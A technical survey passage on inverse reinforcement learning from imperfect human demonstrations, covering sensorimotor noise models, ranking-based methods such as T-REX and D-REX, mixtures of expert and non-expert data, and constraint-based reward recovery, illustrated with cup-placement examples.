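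Some of these assumptions are modest. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone does not determine the reward and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known. If an operator agrees to put a cup on a marked spot 4 cm from the edge and it lands 3 cm from the edge on average, we can reasonably assume that the operator was aiming for the spot, which makes the 1 cm difference an error rather than a preference.

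## Can the person's errors be modelled and removed?

If an operator consistently places a cup 1 cm past a marked spot, a learner can subtract 1 cm from later demonstrations. Other errors vary, and removing them requires a model of how they arise. Researchers have built such models for noise in a person's senses and muscles, noise in the learner's own sensors, false beliefs about the equipment, and lack of practice. Each model relies on information the learner must have before it sees the demonstrations.

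### Tracking what the person believes

An operator doesn't know exactly where the cup is, so they act on an estimate that the recording doesn't contain. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) presents a method that infers cost weights while accounting for that unrecorded estimate. The method uses Todorov's equations for signal-dependent noise and assumes that the person moves as well as that noise permits.

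In the model, the person's estimate x̃ and command u develop as follows:

x̃ₜ₊₁ = A x̃ₜ + B uₜ + Kₜ(yₜ − H x̃ₜ) + E ηₜ, with uₜ = −Lₜ x̃ₜ.

The first two terms predict the next state. The gain Kₜ sets how strongly the person corrects this prediction when the sensory signal yₜ differs from what they expected, and E ηₜ is noise in the estimate. The gain Lₜ turns the estimate into a command. Both gains depend on the cost weights, so the movement carries information about the weights.

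The learner sees the true state xₜ but not the person's estimate, sensory signals or commands. It therefore keeps a bell curve that describes what the person probably believes. For each candidate set of weights, it does the following:

1. It computes the gains Lₜ and Kₜ with Todorov's method.
2. Using its current belief about the person's estimate, it predicts the next state and the next estimate together.
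3. It notes how probable the recorded next state was under this prediction.
4. It uses the recorded state to revise its belief about the person's estimate, then returns to step 2.

Multiplying the probabilities from step 3 gives the likelihood of the weights, and a search algorithm looks for the weights with the highest likelihood.

Step 2 has no exact solution. The command depends on an estimate the learner doesn't know, and execution noise multiplies that command by a second random number. The product of two bell-curve variables does not follow a bell curve, so Schultheis and colleagues approximate its distribution with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance, a method called moment matching.

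Suppose a cup is 10 cm from its target, and the learner believes that the person's estimate of this distance has a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. Under one candidate set of weights, the person tries to cover half the estimated distance in the next step, with execution noise of 20%. The predicted remaining distance has a mean of 5 cm and a variance of

0.5² × [1² + 0.2² × (10² + 1²)] = 1.26 cm².

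If the recording shows the cup 4 cm from the target, the cup moved 1 cm further than predicted. Execution noise makes up 80% of the predicted variance, so the learner attributes 0.8 cm of the difference to the hand and 0.2 cm to a misjudged distance. It now estimates that the person thought the target was about 10.4 cm away. Weights under which the person covers 60% of the distance would make the same observation about 1.2 times as probable, so a single step is only weak evidence about the weights.

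### What happens without signal-dependent noise?

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches with three unknown weights, one on effort throughout the movement and one each on speed and acceleration at the end. They inferred the weights from 100 reaches at a time, then repeated the test with learners that assumed noise of a constant size.

| Noise assumed by the learner | Typical error in the logarithm of the weights |
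|---|---|
| Signal-dependent | 0.027 |
| Constant, set to the average noise in the simulated reaches | 0.702 |
| Constant, without that adjustment | 1.766 |

If these are natural logarithms, the typical errors are about 3%, a factor of 2 and a factor of 6. The middle row makes the constant-noise model look better than it would with real data, because a researcher could not easily find the average noise level without already knowing the true weights.

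The earlier example of a single command shows one way such errors can arise. A person with noise c and aversion to effort r chooses the command d/(1 + c² + r). If c is 0.2 and r is 0.01, a learner that assumes constant noise attributes all of c² + r to effort and infers r = 0.05, five times the true value.

The method also did well on a model of eye movements, apart from a few outliers, and on 2,000 randomly generated control problems. Using four times as many reaches cut the error to about a third. When the learner had only noisy positions, it still reconstructed the simulated person's beliefs about position, speed and acceleration quite accurately.

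The only real recordings in the study came from a rhesus monkey, which reached for targets and held its hand on them for a reward. Movements simulated with the inferred weights closely resembled the monkey's. Since nobody knows the monkey's true weights, this shows that the model can reproduce the movements but not that the inferred weights are right.

In these tests, the learner was given everything except the weights, including the arm's mechanics, the size of each kind of noise and the quadratic form of the cost. The mechanics also had to be linear. Schultheis and colleagues argue that researchers often have accurate models of the tasks they study and of people's noise. That is plausible for reaching in a laboratory, but less so for someone steering an unfamiliar robot. The method also assumes that people act optimally given their noise, so it would still treat a habitual overshoot as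 a preference.

### Estimating the noise as well

*Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the learner knows the size of the noise. Its algorithm predicts the average movement and its scatter at each moment, then compares both with the data. It adjusts the cost weights and the noise levels in turn, for a fixed number of rounds (three in the tests).

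In a test on a simulated reach lasting 0.4 seconds, the fitted model reproduced the average positions and speeds almost perfectly and explained at least 96.5% of the changes in scatter over time. The estimated size of the command-dependent noise was within 3% of the true value. But the estimated effort weights were wrong by 41%, and one of the estimated weights on final speed was almost five times its true value.

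The worst errors were in the estimates of perceptual noise. The simulated person saw their hand's position with a standard deviation of 2 cm, but the fitted model put that standard deviation at about 14 m in one direction. It described someone who had practically no idea where their hand was, yet its movements looked right. Karg and colleagues explain that the person's own filtering compensates for noisy observations, so perceptual noise has little effect on the movement.

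The algorithm received the exact average and scatter of the simulated movement, so these errors did not come from too little data. Either the search stopped too early or quite different weights produce nearly the same movement. A close match to a person's average movement and scatter is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. Searching for longer would be slow, since the search already took 19.9 hours, compared with about four minutes for a model with constant noise.

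*Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* (2023) continues this approach and dismisses earlier methods that covered only constant noise or selected parameters as impractical special cases. *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) applies the approach to recordings of people. It uses the fitted costs and noise levels to design an automatic controller that shares a task with a person and either preserves or reduces the person's natural variability. For that purpose, predicting the movement well may matter more than finding the true weights.

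*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends belief tracking to non-linear mechanics by treating the system as linear near the expected path. Its model combines sensory and motor noise with the choice noise of maximum causal entropy, so scatter in the person's behaviour doesn't all have to be attributed to the same kind of noise.

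Straub and colleagues examined how people act to gather information, using a test problem in which an agent sees better in some places than in others. An operator might, for example, take a cup on a detour to get a clearer view of the table's edge. A learner without a model of perception could infer that the operator prefers the longer route. Straub and colleagues report that their method can separate perceptual uncertainty from the costs in such cases. The learner must be given the general form of the mechanics, the cost and the person's way of updating beliefs, but it can estimate their unknown parameters.

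### When the learner's own sensors are noisy

The learner's observations of the demonstration may also be noisy. Arora and Doshi describe methods that treat the demonstrator's true states as hidden and model how those states produce the observations.

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, studied an extreme case, in which a robot has to learn the habits of a patrolling robot that it can hear but mostly cannot see. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so it provides evidence about the patroller's position, and changes in loudness provide evidence about the patroller's direction.

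Their algorithm uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current reward to calculate the probability of each possible trajectory, given the sounds. Then it fits a maximum entropy reward to the average features of those trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. There are usually too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm samples them.

Suppose an operator carries a cup to the left of a laptop 90% of the time, and a sensor reports the correct side 80% of the time. The sensor then reports "left" in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. In a Boltzmann model, a learner that doesn't account for the sensor's errors infers a reward difference between the two sides that is less than half the real one.

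Expectation maximisation starts from the same 74%. If 74% of movements are to the left, a "left" report has a 92% chance of being correct and a "right" report has a 42% chance of being wrong. Using these probabilities to recount the movements to the left raises the estimate to 79%. The next round gives 82%, and further rounds approach the true value of 90%.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the sensor model. If the learner believes the sensor is right 90% of the time, the estimate settles at 80% instead. Shahryari and Doshi also assume that the demonstrator knows its own state perfectly, which suits a patrolling robot better than a person. The extended version of the method from Schultheis and colleagues handles imperfect perception in both the person and the learner.

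*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes another remedy for noisy features, which assumes that demonstrators tend to act alike in similar states. This smooths out noise and needs only a measure of similarity, but it could blur a real threshold, such as the distance from the edge at which an operator starts to brake.

### Separating intended from executed commands

Receding-horizon IRL addresses noise that enters after the demonstrator has chosen an action. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator intends a command u but that the system executes v, which follows a bell curve centred on u with covariance Σ. They divide the cost of each step into two parts:

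cost = g(x) + (λ/2) uᵀΣ⁻¹u.

The first part, g, depends only on the state, and a neural network learns it. The second is a fixed penalty on effort. The algorithm takes a short stretch of a demonstration, simulates many noisy command sequences from the same starting state, and gives more weight to those with lower cost. It then lowers the cost of the states in the demonstration and raises the cost of those in the simulations. If the assumed noise is about right, similar scatter appears in both, so it has little effect on the learned cost.

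Working on short stretches makes the method practical for complicated systems. The learner needs a simulator that it can restart from any state, but it doesn't need the simulator's equations or a record of the commands.

The formula for effort is convenient, but it doesn't fit human movement well. Because it contains the inverse of Σ, it assigns less effort to the same command as noise increases. Signal-dependent noise has the opposite effect on people, giving them a reason to avoid large commands when their noise is high. Xu, Gao and Hsu acknowledge that treating human error as a bell curve sacrifices some realism.

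They tested the method on six simulated tasks. The demonstrators were computer-trained policies with added noise, not people. For four of the tasks, the table shows the learned policy's score divided by the demonstrator's. The comparison method, f-IRL, matches the distribution of states that the demonstrator visits.

| Task | Receding horizon, no noise | f-IRL, no noise | Receding horizon, high noise | f-IRL, high noise |
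|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Car racing from images | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Receding-horizon IRL handled noise much better than the leading methods of 2022. But the ratios compare the learned policy's score with the noisy demonstrator's, which could be very low. High noise cut the ant demonstrator's score by 96%, from 5,759 to 253, so a ratio of 0.91 means the learned policy scored slightly below 253.

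In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether a cost learned from noise-free demonstrations could be used to train policies in noisy environments. At high noise, the hopper's score was 67% of the noise-free demonstrator's, and the ant's was 15%. A robot that learns from a person usually faces the reverse situation, because the person's demonstrations are noisy and the robot can move more precisely. These experiments don't show how well the learned cost would work in that case.

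### False beliefs about how things move

If an operator always overshoots because they misjudge the robot's inertia, random noise cannot explain the error. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred such false beliefs from behaviour. As *Supervised Reward Inference* explains, their approach uses demonstrations of tasks with known rewards to estimate how people think the environment responds to their actions. The learner can then interpret a new demonstration based on what the person expected to happen.

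Suppose an operator releases the controls while the gripper is moving at 20 cm/s, expecting it to coast for 2 cm, but it coasts for 3 cm. Trials with marked spots would show this 1 cm overshoot. If the gripper slows at a constant rate, its coasting distance grows with the square of its speed. At 40 cm/s, the operator expects it to coast for 8 cm and it coasts for 12 cm, an overshoot of 4 cm. A learner that always subtracts 1 cm would be wrong by 3 cm at this speed, while one that has inferred the operator's belief about coasting would correct the full 4 cm.

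This requires practice tasks with known rewards, an accurate model of the real robot and a reasonable guess about the kind of mistake people make. The operator's false belief must also stay the same between the practice tasks and the real one, but an operator who repeatedly sees the gripper overshoot will probably start to release the controls earlier.

Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the bias without specifying its form. Their first algorithm trains a neural network, designed to imitate planning, to predict biased demonstrators' policies from known rewards. For a new demonstrator, it keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network predicts the observed policy. The algorithm needs many tasks with known rewards and the demonstrator's complete policy in each. *Supervised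 Reward Inference* notes that nobody has extended it beyond small problems with finitely many states.

### How a known error can reveal more than perfect behaviour

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality*, found that a learner can infer more about the reward from a person's irrational behaviour than from perfect behaviour, if it models the irrationality correctly. This is because perfect behaviour is often the same for many different rewards, and a bias can make behaviour depend on differences between them that a perfect decision-maker would ignore.

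Suppose an operator can put a cup down immediately on a spot worth 1 or carry it to a better spot worth w. A patient operator doesn't mind the delay. A short-sighted operator halves the value of the better spot for every second it takes to get there.

| Time to the better spot | Patient operator goes there if | Short-sighted operator goes there if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | w > 1 | w > 2 |
| 2 seconds | w > 1 | w > 4 |
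| 3 seconds | w > 1 | w > 8 |

If w is 6, the patient operator always goes to the better spot, which shows only that w is more than 1. The short-sighted operator goes there when it is one or two seconds away, but not three. From this, a learner that accounts for the bias can infer that w is between 4 and 8.

This advantage disappears if the model of the bias is wrong. A learner that assumes the operator is patient would take the refusal at three seconds as evidence that w is less than 1. Even a learner that models the operator as short-sighted would place w between 2.8 and 4.6 if it assumed that each second removes 40% of the value instead of 50%. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites both Chan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues for evidence that wrong models of people can lead to severely incorrect rewards.

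An unsteady hand can be informative in the same way, although it isn't irrational. In the earlier example, where each centimetre from the table's edge loses one point, an operator with a perfectly steady hand aims right at the edge whatever the penalty for a fall, so the learner cannot infer the size of the penalty. With a scatter of 1 cm, the best aim is 1.7 cm from the edge for a penalty of 10 points, 2.7 cm for 100 and 3.5 cm for 1,000. The learner can therefore infer the penalty from the safety margin, but only if it has an accurate estimate of the scatter. If it estimates the scatter at 1.2 cm, it will infer from a margin of 2.7 cm that the penalty is about 39 points instead of 100.

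### Learning the correction from examples

*Supervised Reward Inference* learns to predict rewards from behaviour without modelling the person. It trains a neural network on many tasks, each with examples of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network summarises the behaviour, and another uses this summary to predict the reward of any state. If operators consistently land 1 cm beyond marked spots, the network can learn to place the reward 1 cm before the landing point without representing the cause of the error.

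The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions approach the probability-weighted average of all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour. A robot that maximises this average does as well as the available evidence allows, because expected return is a weighted sum of rewards.

A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one. In one test, simulated demonstrators reached for the wrong place, sometimes the mirror image of the goal. The network performed substantially better with these demonstrations than with very noisy ones, because each wrong place still corresponded to one goal. In another test, a robot arm only gestured towards where an object should go. Using the learned rewards, a robot picked up the object and moved it 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% using the true reward. Methods that imitated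 the gestures made no progress.

The method also had the best overall average on Shah and colleagues' gridworld tests, and did at least as well as their first algorithm with every type of demonstrator.

These results required a lot of labelled data. The next table shows the average progress towards the goal when the demonstrators circled a wrong position.

| Training data | Reaching for a point | Picking up and placing an object |
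|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 93% | 78% |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 labelled states each | 87% | 77% |
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 50% | 2% |

The demonstrators were programs, and the simulator supplied the true rewards. With people, a researcher can label the reward for a marked spot, but not the reward that reflects how much an operator fears a fall. The demonstrators must also behave in the same way in training and in use, so a network trained on one group of operators may fail with someone who makes different errors. Most failures in the experiments came from gaps in the labelled states. When the robot explored states unlike the training data, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the robot exploited them.

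### Demonstrators who are still learning

A correction based on a demonstrator's earlier errors may be wrong if the demonstrator has since improved. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses two models of learning to analyse what an observer can infer while the demonstrator is still discovering which actions work.

The first model assumes only that the demonstrator's average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best action from the start. An observer can then do almost as well as the demonstrator by recommending whatever the demonstrator did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the demonstrator's.

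However, the observer cannot learn the full reward under this assumption. If the demonstrator always chooses the same grip, the other grips may be much worse or equally good, and the demonstrator has no regret in either case. More demonstrations of that grip don't show whether the others are worse, or by how much.

The second model assumes that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula and that their reward estimates become accurate over time. The demonstrator's continuing mistakes provide the missing information. The observer counts how often the demonstrator chooses each action, then takes the logarithms of these frequencies and divides by β to estimate the rewards. The paper proves that the observer's average error approaches zero if the demonstrator's estimates improve quickly enough.

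Early mistakes can bias the inferred reward for a long time. Suppose an operator chooses between two grips at random for the first 100 attempts, then picks the better one 90% of the time. After 1,000 attempts, the operator has picked the better grip 86% of the time overall, and the inferred difference in reward is 17% too small. After 10,000 attempts, the inferred difference is still 2% too small. Discarding the first 100 attempts would remove this error, but the observer would have to know when the operator stopped learning.

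The observer also has to know β and must have seen every action at least once. The guarantee is much weaker if the demonstrator rarely chooses some actions. The method counts repeated choices from a finite list, so the guarantee doesn't cover continuous movements, which an operator almost never repeats exactly.

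## Can a good reward be learned when every demonstrator is imperfect?

Removing a person's errors requires either a detailed model of the person or practice tasks with known rewards. A learner needs neither if it has some information about the quality of the demonstrations. If one attempt at setting down a cup is clearly better than another, the difference is evidence about the reward, even if both are poor.

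### Learning from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which needs a set of demonstrations and a ranking from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and training adjusts the network until better demonstrations have higher totals. For a pair in which demonstration j is better than demonstration i, with predicted totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the loss is

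L = −log [exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))].

The fraction is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two whole movements. The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the better movement 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. T-REX compares short pieces of the demonstrations, which gives thousands of training pairs from about a dozen recordings. A robot then learns to maximise the reward by trial and error.

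Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations near-optimal, so the robot usually ends up about as good as the demonstrator. T-REX only requires the reward to match a ranking of the demonstrations, so the reward can score an undemonstrated movement higher than all of them. The ranking also rules out the zero reward, which would score every demonstration equally.

However, the ranking may not show when a change stops being an improvement. Suppose three attempts put the cup 3, 2 and 1 cm beyond a marked spot, ranked in that order from worst to best. A penalty on distance from the spot fits this ranking, but so does a reward for always stopping sooner, which would make the robot stop far too early. The learner needs an attempt that falls short of the spot to tell these rewards apart.

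In most of the tests, the demonstrators were partly trained programs, and the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. T-REX was given 12 demonstrations of each of eight Atari games, and the best of its three training runs beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. In Breakout it scored 221 against 32, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. A simulated two-legged runner travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration, while a four-legged one travelled 7.3, compared with 54.6.

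Trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It failed in two games that required finding a way through a maze.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. In one simulated task, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority choices were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. T-REX scored almost nothing in Enduro, which had the least accurate ranking.

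### Adding noise to make worse demonstrations

Ranking takes time, and people find it hard to rank demonstrations of similar quality. D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, presented as an automatic alternative, works as follows:

1. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. It runs the copy with several levels of noise. At noise level η, each action has a probability η of being replaced by a random one.
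3. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. It applies T-REX to this ranking.

Brown and colleagues also derived a condition that guarantees the robot will outperform the demonstrator:

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ).

J* is the best possible return and J_D is the demonstrations' average return, both under the true reward. The term e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's total between the best policy and the robot's policy. The result assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

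Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot matches the best policy's feature totals exactly. If the reward is wrong by at most 0.01, the guarantee holds only if the demonstrator falls more than 2 points short of the best return. If the reward is wrong by up to 0.1, the shortfall must exceed 20 points. It is therefore harder to guarantee that the robot will beat a good demonstrator, and nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

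Rankings can quickly narrow the set of possible reward functions. Each correctly ranked pair rules out the feature weights that would reverse its order. By a simplified calculation, a random pair eliminates about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven pairs eliminate more than 99%. Pairs made by adding noise are less varied because they all compare noisy versions of one copied policy.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks, counting the best of three training runs. The demonstrators were partly trained programs. In one of the eight, the game Q\*bert, D-REX scored 22,544 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole.

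The method assumes that more noise makes performance steadily worse. This was nearly true in the tests, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that it may not hold in more complex tasks.

Human error raises a further difficulty, since random actions do not reproduce habitual mistakes. Suppose an operator always overshoots by 1 cm, and added noise scatters the copy's landings around that point with standard deviation σ. If the learner considers a penalty on squared distance from a target at m cm, the average penalty is

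(1 − m)² + σ².

This rises with σ for every m, so on average the noise ranking fits every target. Individual pairs fit best at m = 1, because with any other target, the noisier attempt in a pair is more often the closer one. The learner therefore mistakes the overshoot for the goal.

*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) gives two other reasons why adding noise may be a poor way to represent bad performance. Noise has little effect while the robot is idle but a large effect during a difficult manoeuvre. Random behaviour also isn't the worst possible, since a simulated runner that acts at random stays roughly where it is, while a worse policy would run backwards.

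### Predicting reward from the amount of noise

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proved that with three noise levels, D-REX's loss puts the middle demonstration's reward exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same middle reward as 0%, 50% and 100%.

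In ten simulated tasks, they found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as the noise level η increases:

S(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

The constants set the curve's height, steepness and position. On average, these curves explained 99.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

Their method, self-supervised reward regression, first learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits an S-curve to the scores. It then trains a new reward to minimise the average of

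(total reward of the run − S(η))².

In three simulated running tasks, the correlation between learned and true rewards was between 0.94 and 0.97. For the four-legged runner, it was 0.97, compared with 0.62 for D-REX. Robots trained on the learned rewards scored 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration.

Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis by guiding it through five weak strokes. The trained robot returned the ball 32% faster, and the ball's downward acceleration, which increases with spin, was 14% higher. These figures cover only successful strokes, and 25% of the robot's strokes failed.

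The method suits the weakness in these human demonstrations, because a faster stroke continues a trend that adding noise reveals. Correcting a habitual overshoot would not continue such a trend. The rough reward is learned from the same flawed demonstrations, so it may already favour the overshoot, and fitting a smooth curve to its scores would not correct that.

Chen and colleagues (2021) also tried making the copied policy worse by training it on fewer demonstrations, using smaller networks, or pushing many of the network's weights towards zero. Pushing weights towards zero raised the correlation to 0.996 for the two-legged runner, but gave only 0.74 for the four-legged one. None of the three alternatives produced a four-legged runner as good as the average demonstration. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task.

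### Mixtures of good and bad demonstrators

Sometimes part of the data comes from experts, but the learner doesn't know which part. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) models such data as a mixture, with a share α from experts and 1 − α from others. A method that matches the whole data set reproduces the mixture. If the cup is placed at the right spot, 4 cm from the edge, in 60% of demonstrations and at 1 cm in the other 40%, the robot will put it at 1 cm in 40% of attempts.

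Confidence weighting reduces the influence of doubtful demonstrations. Tangkaratt and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues in which some demonstrations are labelled with the probability that they came from an expert. The method uses these probabilities to estimate α and the non-experts' behaviour.

A simpler version shows why the scores must be accurate. Suppose a learner weights each placement by its score. Perfect scores of 1 for good placements and 0 for bad ones give an average position of 4 cm, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 3.8 cm. With perfect scores, the learner could tolerate any share of bad data below 100%, although few recordings would count if most were bad. But if only 10% of placements were good, the imperfect scores would give an average of 2.5 cm.

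Tangkaratt and colleagues' method needs no scores, but more than half of the data must come from experts. It trains a classifier g to distinguish the demonstrations from a comparison set. A share λ of the comparison set is non-expert behaviour, and the rest comes from the robot's current policy. The classifier's loss ℓ must be symmetric, meaning that ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) always equals a constant C.

Let κ be the share of the robot's behaviour that matches the experts. The average loss then simplifies to

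½[α − κ(1 − λ)](L_E − L_N) + C/2,

where L_E and L_N are the averages of ℓ(g) over expert and non-expert behaviour. The bad demonstrations change only the number in square brackets. As long as that number is positive, the best classifier is the one that would best separate experts from non-experts in correctly labelled data. With λ = ½, it is positive for every κ if α is above ½. The robot then improves by behaving in ways that the classifier rates as expert.

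In practice, nobody has labelled the non-expert behaviour, so the method uses demonstrations that a classifier currently rates as non-expert. Two classifiers label data for each other, a technique called co-training, to stop either from reinforcing its own mistakes. Tangkaratt and colleagues report that the method was more robust than leading alternatives in simulated control tasks. The method learns a policy and discards the classifier, so it does not produce a reward that a robot could use elsewhere.

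These methods can't help if every operator is imperfect in the same way. If everyone sets the cup down 1 cm too far from the edge, there are no expert recordings to find.

### Turning each shortfall into a constraint

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no expert data. The method requires a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's return can fall short of the best possible return. It keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

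To write this as equations, let dₖ be the list of how often demonstrator k uses each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for less and the whole list adding up to one. Let r be the list of rewards for the same pairs. The demonstrator's return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the sum of rewards times frequencies, r·dₖ. The shortfall is

SubOpt(r, dₖ) = max r·d − r·dₖ,

where the maximum covers every possible behaviour d. If the declared limit is εₖ, the reward must satisfy

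r·(d − dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every d.

Each of these constraints is linear in r. There are too many behaviours to check one at a time, so the method adds a value v(s) for each state and requires

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, and

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator.

The first condition makes v(s) at least as large as any return available from state s. The second keeps each shortfall within its limit. Both are linear in r and v, so a standard linear programming solver can find rewards that satisfy them. Kim and colleagues also require rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, because otherwise the learner could satisfy any positive limit by making every reward tiny.

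Tremor, habitual overshoot and distraction affect the constraints only through how much they reduce the demonstrator's return. The learner therefore needs the size of that reduction, but not a theory of how the errors arise.

### Two operators who err in opposite directions

Suppose the right place for a cup is m = 4 cm from the edge, but the learner doesn't know m. It does know that landing at x costs (x − m)². Operator A always lands at 3 cm and operator B always lands at 6 cm, so their true losses are 1 and 4. If these are also the declared limits, the constraints are

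(3 − m)² ≤ 1, so m lies between 2 and 4, and

(6 − m)² ≤ 4, so m lies between 4 and 8.

The only value that satisfies both is 4 cm. Averaging the two operators' positions would give 4.5 cm, because their errors differ in size.

This works because the learner is restricted to rewards with a single peak. If every position could have its own reward, a reward function that assigned ½ at 3 cm, ½ at 6 cm and 0 at 4 cm would make both operators optimal, and no limit, however accurate, could exclude it. Opposite errors therefore help only if the form of the reward function relates the rewards at the positions people reached to the rewards at the positions between them.

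### What does another demonstrator add?

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of feasible rewards, because it adds a constraint. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator with limit ε′ strictly shrinks the set if

ε′ < q/n.

Here n is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and q is the share of the new demonstrator's time spent on other pairs. The theorem assumes that all the declared limits are true, so the right rewards remain in the set.

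The proof assigns a reward of 1/n to each of the n pairs visited so far and zero to all others. This reward makes the earlier demonstrators optimal, so it is in the set. The new demonstrator earns nothing for a share q of the time, so it falls short of optimal by q/n. If this shortfall exceeds the declared limit, the new constraint removes the reward. With 20 visited pairs and q = 0.3, the constraint removes it only if the limit is below 0.015.

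This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding a demonstrator removes rewards from the set exactly when ε′ is smaller than that demonstrator's largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. In the cup example, operator A alone leaves targets from 2 to 4 cm. Operator B's largest loss over that range is (6 − 2)² = 16, so adding operator B removes targets only if the limit for B is below 16.

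### When do the constraints recover the right rewards?

Let d\* be the best behaviour under the true reward. Kim and colleagues define the gap as the largest shortfall of d\* under any reward left in the set. A gap of zero means every remaining reward makes d\* optimal. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the declared limits are true.

One theorem applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally:

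gap ≤ min (‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε).

Here d is a weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviours, ε is the average of their limits with the same weights, and ‖d − d\*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of frequencies. This theorem does not help in the cup example. A mixture of two-thirds operator A and one-third operator B places the cup at 4 cm on average but never at 4 cm itself, so ‖d − d\*‖₁ takes its largest possible value, 2.

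The other theorem does not require anyone to be close to optimal. Consider each wrong reward r̃ under which d\* falls short by more than δ. Suppose that for each one there is a reward r′ that makes d\* optimal and a demonstrator k such that

- (r̃ − r′)·(d\* − dₖ) > 0, meaning that d\* leads demonstrator k by more under r̃ than under r′;
- demonstrator k's shortfall under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ, meaning that the limit has little slack.

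Then the gap is at most δ. This follows because demonstrator k's shortfall under r̃ equals the shortfall of d\* plus the lead of d\* over k. The shortfall of d\* is more than δ and its lead is more than εₖ − δ, so their sum exceeds εₖ and the constraint for demonstrator k excludes r̃.

The cup example follows the same steps, although the theorem covers finite lists of states and actions. Under the wrong target of 5 cm, landing at 4 cm would have a loss of 1 and operator A's landing a loss of 4, so the lead is 3, compared with 1 under the true target. Operator A's loss exceeds the limit of 1, which excludes the 5 cm target. Operator A's landing excludes every target above 4 cm in this way, and operator B's excludes every target below it.

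The theorem requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator exposes it and the limit for that demonstrator is nearly exact. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators is enough if δ is positive and a slightly stronger condition holds.

### Tests on a grid and a language model

Many rewards can remain in the set, including the constant reward. To choose one, Kim and colleagues maximise the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known to be worse.

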